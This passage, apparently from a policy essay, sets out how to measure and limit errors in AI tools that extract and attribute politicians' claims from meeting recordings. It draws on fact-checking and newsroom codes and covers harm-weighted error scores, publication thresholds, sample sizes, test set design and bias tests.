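4. The tool publishes a claim only when its confidence exceeds a stated level, and otherwise abstains.

### What existing codes require

Fact-checkers, parliaments and news agencies already have rules for handling other people's words. The International Fact-Checking Network assesses organisations against the 31 criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Members must identify their evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and use primary sources where suitable ones exist. They must also try to contact whoever made the claim, but they needn't wait indefinitely for a reply. If the speaker then adds caveats, the fact-checker may go on checking the original claim. That is fair only if the record of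 the original claim includes the caveats the speaker gave at the time, but no criterion specifically requires members to check the exact wording or who spoke. This omission matters much more for a tool that starts from an automatic transcript than for someone who has just listened to the speech.

Parliaments pay more attention to who spoke. *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), a guide for smaller parliaments from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a global association of parliaments, describes two rounds of review. Trained editors correct the software's draft against the audio, then a senior editor checks the final text against the audio again and confirms that every speaker is properly attributed. The guide also describes three ways to identify speakers. Staff in Canada and Estonia note names and times during the session, which the IPU considers the most accurate method. Bahrain and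 Brazil use software trained on members' voices, which can confuse members who sound alike. In a hybrid method, software separates the voices and staff name them. If a council clerk kept a log like Canada's and published it, accountability tools would rely much less on guesswork about who spoke.

Official bodies often describe the accuracy they want in words. *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (Frappier and Evraire, 2026) lists "high fidelity to the spoken word" among the Canadian House of Commons' criteria for choosing a system. The British justice minister Sackman was asked in Parliament how accurate AI transcripts of trials would need to be, and replied that court transcripts must be "of a very high standard" (*Law Reporting*, 2025). A developer would have to turn either phrase into a number before testing a tool against it.

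News agencies have the strictest rules on wording. The Associated Press's *Telling the Story* forbids reporters to alter a quotation, even to fix its grammar. They may paraphrase a confusing one, but must leave it out if its meaning is too unclear to paraphrase accurately, which is a form of abstention. Reuters' *Standards & Values* lets reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same. Both agencies also expect reporters to mention a smile or gesture that affects the meaning, which a tool that reads only transcripts can't do. In the Online News Association's example of the danger of partial quotation, a president says, "I will go to war … but only if necessary," and a quotation that stopped at "war" would omit the condition.

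| Code | Attribution | Correction | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCN | Identify the evidence so that readers can repeat the check. | Correct openly, and try to reach people who saw the original. | Try to contact whoever made the claim. |
| IPU transcription guide | Compare the text with the audio and verify every speaker. | Fix errors before publication. No rule for later ones. | No rule. |
| Associated Press | Never alter a quotation or take it out of context. | Correct mistakes fully and quickly. | Make significant efforts to reach anyone portrayed negatively. |
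| Reuters | Use representative quotations and give their context. | Correct promptly, clearly and comprehensively. | Seek fair comment, but don't let sources retract or materially change a quotation. |

The correction rule comes from the Associated Press's statement of values (2006). Reuters's rule on replies would suit an accountability tool. An operator could ask Baker whether a record is accurate without giving Baker the right to rewrite it.

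These duties still apply when software does the work. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, revised its voluntary code in October 2026 with 93% of voting members in favor, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The draft included the line "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness", quoted in ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). The Associated Press now lets its journalists use AI for transcription and summaries but requires a journalist to review all the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

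None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. Requiring someone to review every claim doesn't remove the need for one, because reviewing the 700 or so claims from a single debate, at two minutes each, would take more than 23 hours. Operators who can't spare that much time will publish some claims unreviewed, which the Associated Press would not allow. The four requirements are therefore looser than the agency's rule, and an operator can justify the difference only by measuring how often the unreviewed claims are wrong.

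### Scoring whole claims

A false record harms someone whichever step caused the error, so the finished record is the right thing to score. Suppose a tool transcribes the words correctly for 97% of claims, names the right speaker for 97%, preserves the content and strength for 98%, and recognises the kind of speech act for 98%. If the errors are independent, the share of records with no error is:

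0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

Although no step fails more than 3% of the time, nearly 10% of the records are wrong, or about 67 in a debate with 700 claims. To get 99% of records right, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 99.75% of the time.

The errors may not be independent, since overlapping speech can cause both a wrong word and a wrong name in the same claim. The share of wrong records would range from 3%, if the errors coincided as much as possible, to 10%, if they never did. Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. A developer therefore can't calculate the true error rate from the scores for each step, and has to check finished records against the recording.

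For each record, the checker should ask whether this person made this claim on this occasion, at this strength and as an assertion. If any of these is wrong, the whole record is wrong. Partial credit would hide the errors that matter most. For example, the incorrect record "Baker wants to stop treating the water" would score well because it has the right speaker, the right meeting and nearly all the right words.

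The developer also has to report how many claims the tool missed for each speaker, so that a tool can't score well by leaving out difficult claims or speakers.

### Weighting errors by harm

A tool that names the wrong seconder of a motion has made a mistake that few people will notice. One that reports "Chen accused the mayor of taking a bribe" may have damaged two careers. A simple scale could give a weight of 1 to minor errors, 10 to serious ones, such as reversing someone's position on a budget, and 100 to grave ones, such as a false accusation or confession of a crime. Total harm is the sum of the weights. Here are two invented tools, each tested on 1,000 claims:

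| Tool | Minor errors | Grave errors | Error rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 104 |

Tool B makes a quarter as many errors but does about five times as much harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the developer should publish them with the raw error counts and show whether other weights would change the ranking. Tool A does less harm if a grave error counts for more than 16 minor ones.

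The weight given to a false record should depend on what the record says, because a tool can turn a harmless remark into a serious accusation. It should also reflect the harm to everyone the record mentions. The people who assign weights shouldn't know which tool produced the record or, where possible, the speaker's party.

A developer could lower a tool's weighted average by having it extract more trivial claims. If tool B extracted another 1,000 trivial claims correctly, its harm per claim would halve, but the false accusation would still be online. Grave errors therefore need their own limit, set as a share of the grave claims the tool publishes.

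Grave errors may also be unusually common among the records that people share. Suppose a tool publishes 100,000 records, of which 1% are false. Mistakes such as taking sarcasm literally tend to produce strange statements, so suppose also that one in 20 of the false records is shocking, compared with one in 1,000 of the correct ones. The database then contains 50 shocking records that are false and 99 that are correct. Someone who sees one of these on social media has about a one in three chance of reading a misattribution, even though the tool is 99% accurate.

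### Reporting hard cases separately

Suppose a tool is right about 99% of plain statements but only 60% of sarcastic or quoted ones, which make up 5% of the total. Its overall accuracy is:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.97

The tool is right 97% of the time overall, but it gets 40% of sarcastic or quoted remarks wrong, and these cause about two-thirds of all its errors. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on how common such remarks are. In a heated debate where they make up 20% of the total, the same tool would be right only 91% of the time.

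A developer should publish separate results for hedged, sarcastic and quoted remarks, and for overlapping speech. It should also publish results by language and party, because an overall figure of 97% could mean 98% for one party and 94% for a smaller one, whose members would then have more than their share of false records.

### Setting a threshold for publication

If *p* is the probability that a record is correct, *B* the benefit of publishing a correct record and *H* the harm of publishing a false one, publication does more good than harm on average when:

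p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

With a benefit of 1 and the weights above, the threshold is 50% for claims where an error would be minor, 91% where it would be serious and 99% where it would be grave. In practice 50% is too low, because readers who found that half of the routine records were wrong would stop trusting the rest. An operator might require at least 95% for every claim, and more for those that could do serious damage.

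Voters would gain far more from an accurate record of a council member confessing to taking a bribe than from one of a member seconding a motion. This usually doesn't justify a lower threshold for grave claims, because the operator can have a person check the claim and publish it a few hours later, in line with Reuters's advice to its journalists that "it's better to be late than wrong". *B* is then only the benefit of publishing sooner, which is usually small.

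The threshold works only if the tool's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 99% of the claims it rates at 99% are correct. Developers have to test this separately on hard cases. A tool that misses Baker's sarcasm may give a very high confidence to the claim that Baker wants to stop treating the water, because the words are clear and there is no doubt who said them. No threshold will stop that record, so a person should review serious claims whatever the tool's confidence.

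A tool can still avoid many errors by withholding a small share of claims. If the tool that is 97% accurate detected and withheld four-fifths of the sarcastic and quoted remarks, it would withhold 4% of all claims, and the error rate among published claims would fall from about 3% to 1.4%. It could still publish the withheld exchanges without assigning the speaker a position. The operator should also report how often the tool withholds claims for each speaker, party and language, because members whose remarks it can rarely interpret would otherwise disappear from the record.

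### How many claims to check

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If 1% of a tool's records were false, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* checks without an error, at 95% confidence, is 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks. The limit rises with each error found:

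| Errors found | Upper limit, 300 claims | Upper limit, 3,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

These limits assume that the developer picked the claims at random and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Claims from the same meeting break the second assumption, because one swapped voice label can cause every claim in a speech to be misattributed. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of claims from each meeting and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same meeting. With 30 claims from each of ten meetings and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and a test that finds no errors shows an error rate below about 4%. With three claims from each of 100 meetings and the same correlation, 300 claims are equivalent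 to 250 independent ones.

Random samples also contain few hard cases. If 5% of remarks are sarcastic or quoted, a sample of 300 has about 15 of them, and a tool could get all 15 right with a true error rate on such remarks as high as 18%. A developer should collect hard cases deliberately, report results on them separately, and weight them by how common they are when calculating an overall error rate.

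Testing alone may never be enough for grave claims, which is another reason to have someone check every accusation before publication. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 published accusations is false would require the tool to record 3,000 accusations without an error, more than many councils' archives are likely to contain. The annotators would also have to be more reliable than the tool, since people who mislabel 1% of claims can't confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

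### What the test set should contain

A test set should resemble the recordings that the tool will process, with extra examples of whatever is likely to go wrong:

| Feature | What to include |
|---|---|
| Setting | Council meetings, hearings, interviews, television debates, and podcasts with advertisements and clips |
| Sound | Overlapping speech, one-word replies, similar voices and members whose microphones are off |
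| Strength | Flat assertions, hedges, conditions and evasive answers |
| Kind of speech act | Sarcasm, rhetorical questions, role-play, and sincere remarks that sound absurd |
| Quotation | Rebuttals, approving quotations, letters read aloud and rumours |
| People | All the languages and parties the tool covers, frequent and occasional speakers, and members of the public |

The flat assertions and absurd but sincere remarks test for overcorrection. Without them, a tool could pass by adding "may" to every claim and treating every odd remark as a joke.

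At least three annotators should independently listen to the recording, including the surrounding discussion, and the developer should keep all their answers. If two of them hear sarcasm in Baker's remark and the third doesn't, a majority vote would discard the disagreement and reward a tool for confidently publishing a reading that a reasonable listener rejects. If the tool attributes any single position to the speaker on such items, the test should count it as an error.

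The labelling would take 240 hours if three annotators each spent two minutes on every claim, with 300 claims in each of eight groups. That is a lot for a volunteer project but modest for a company that sells its tool to newsrooms. Several operators could also share the work of labelling one test set.

Forethought suggests "flip tests" for bias in AI systems, which swap the organisation or ideology associated with a position and leave everything else the same. A developer could relabel Adams as a member of the opposing party and extract the same speech again. If "we may have overpaid" becomes "we overpaid" under only one label, the party label is affecting what the tool extracts. A person has to review each change, because some are legitimate. For example, Adams's "we" might refer to a different group under the new label.

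The developer should repeat the whole test after any change to the speech recognizer, the language model or the prompts. Two versions can both score 97% while making different mistakes, so the developer should compare them claim by claim to see whom the change helps and whom it harms. If a supplier can update its model without notice, the operator should use a fixed version or run a shorter test every week. Part of the test set should stay secret, and the developer should replace some of it each year. Otherwise, repeated adjustments will make the tool perform better on the test than on new meetings.

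### Journalists make mistakes too

A defender of these tools could point out that nobody asks reporters to pass such a test. Sources reported misquotations in about a fifth of American newspaper stories, and journalists who use AI have added new errors. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented for a real person, according to the site's *Editor's Note* (2026). Three months later, the New York Times warned its freelancers about using AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). If a tool makes fewer errors than reporters do, keeping it from publishing could leave the public with a less accurate record.

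This objection is a good argument against demanding perfection. It is easy to test by having reporters write records from the same recordings and scoring their records the same way as the tool's. If the tool makes fewer serious errors than the reporters do, the objection holds.

However, a tool with the same error rate as a reporter could still do more harm. A reporter might publish ten quotations from a debate, while a tool that publishes 700 claims and gets 3% wrong adds 21 false records. Reporters also tend to make different mistakes, so a reader can compare their accounts. If 40 newsrooms use the same software, they may all publish the same false claim, and readers will see their agreement as confirmation.

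### Strict thresholds could silence useful tools

Many councils have no reporter in the room, so an imperfect tool may be the only source of information about them. Caution could also favour politicians who speak indirectly, because a tool that withholds every insinuation and sarcastic remark would give them a shorter and cleaner record than members who speak plainly.

Setting the confidence threshold by how much harm a claim could do answers much of this objection. Most claims in a council meeting concern budgets, dates and road repairs, and the tool can publish those at a lower level of confidence. If 30 of the 700 claims in a debate are potentially grave and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes five hours instead of 23. Publishing the exchange without attributing a position to the speaker also keeps the insinuation on record, in the speaker's own words.

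A volunteer group may still not have five hours for review. It could publish just the routine claims and list the passages that nobody has reviewed. Residents would learn less than from a tool that published everything, but they could rely more on what they read.

### Whether errors average out

Forethought expects that reliability scores can still carry a "meaningful signal" despite errors in individual records. This is the best argument for tolerating such errors, and it is largely right when the errors are random.

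Suppose a share *e* of a politician's records actually come from other speakers. If *t* is the share of the politician's own claims that are true and *g* is the share for the other speakers, the expected score is:

score = (1 − e) × t + e × g

Suppose 80% of Adams's claims and 60% of Baker's are true. If the tool swaps 10% of their records at random, Adams scores 78% and Baker 62%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order is still right. With 1,000 claims each, chance variation adds only about 1.3 points of uncertainty to Adams's score, so readers can still tell who is more reliable.

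The result changes when errors affect one person more than another. Suppose Baker is now as reliable as Adams, with 80% of sincere claims true, but one in ten of Baker's recorded claims is a sarcastic remark that the tool took literally and rated false. Baker's score falls to 0.9 × 80%, or 72%. A colleague who never jokes and is right 75% of the time will rank above Baker. Collecting 10,000 claims instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin of error and make Baker's score look more trustworthy, but it wouldn't correct the score.

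Dropped hedges, similar voices and weaker performance in some languages can skew scores in this way. A developer who wants to rely on averaging has to show that error rates are similar across speakers and that the errors don't consistently favor some speakers over others. The separate results for hard cases, parties and languages provide part of that evidence.

Forethought also warns that unreliable politicians will have an incentive to portray the ratings as unreliable, and suggests that people may need to be able to audit individual assessments. If an audit found a few misattributions, those politicians would have a fair complaint, even if their overall scores were about right.

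Averaging doesn't protect a person from a single false record. If a tool gets 999 of Chen's claims right but once falsely reports that Chen accused the mayor of taking a bribe, Chen's score will barely change. But a voter who searches for the mayor's name and the word "bribe" will find the false record and probably none of the others.
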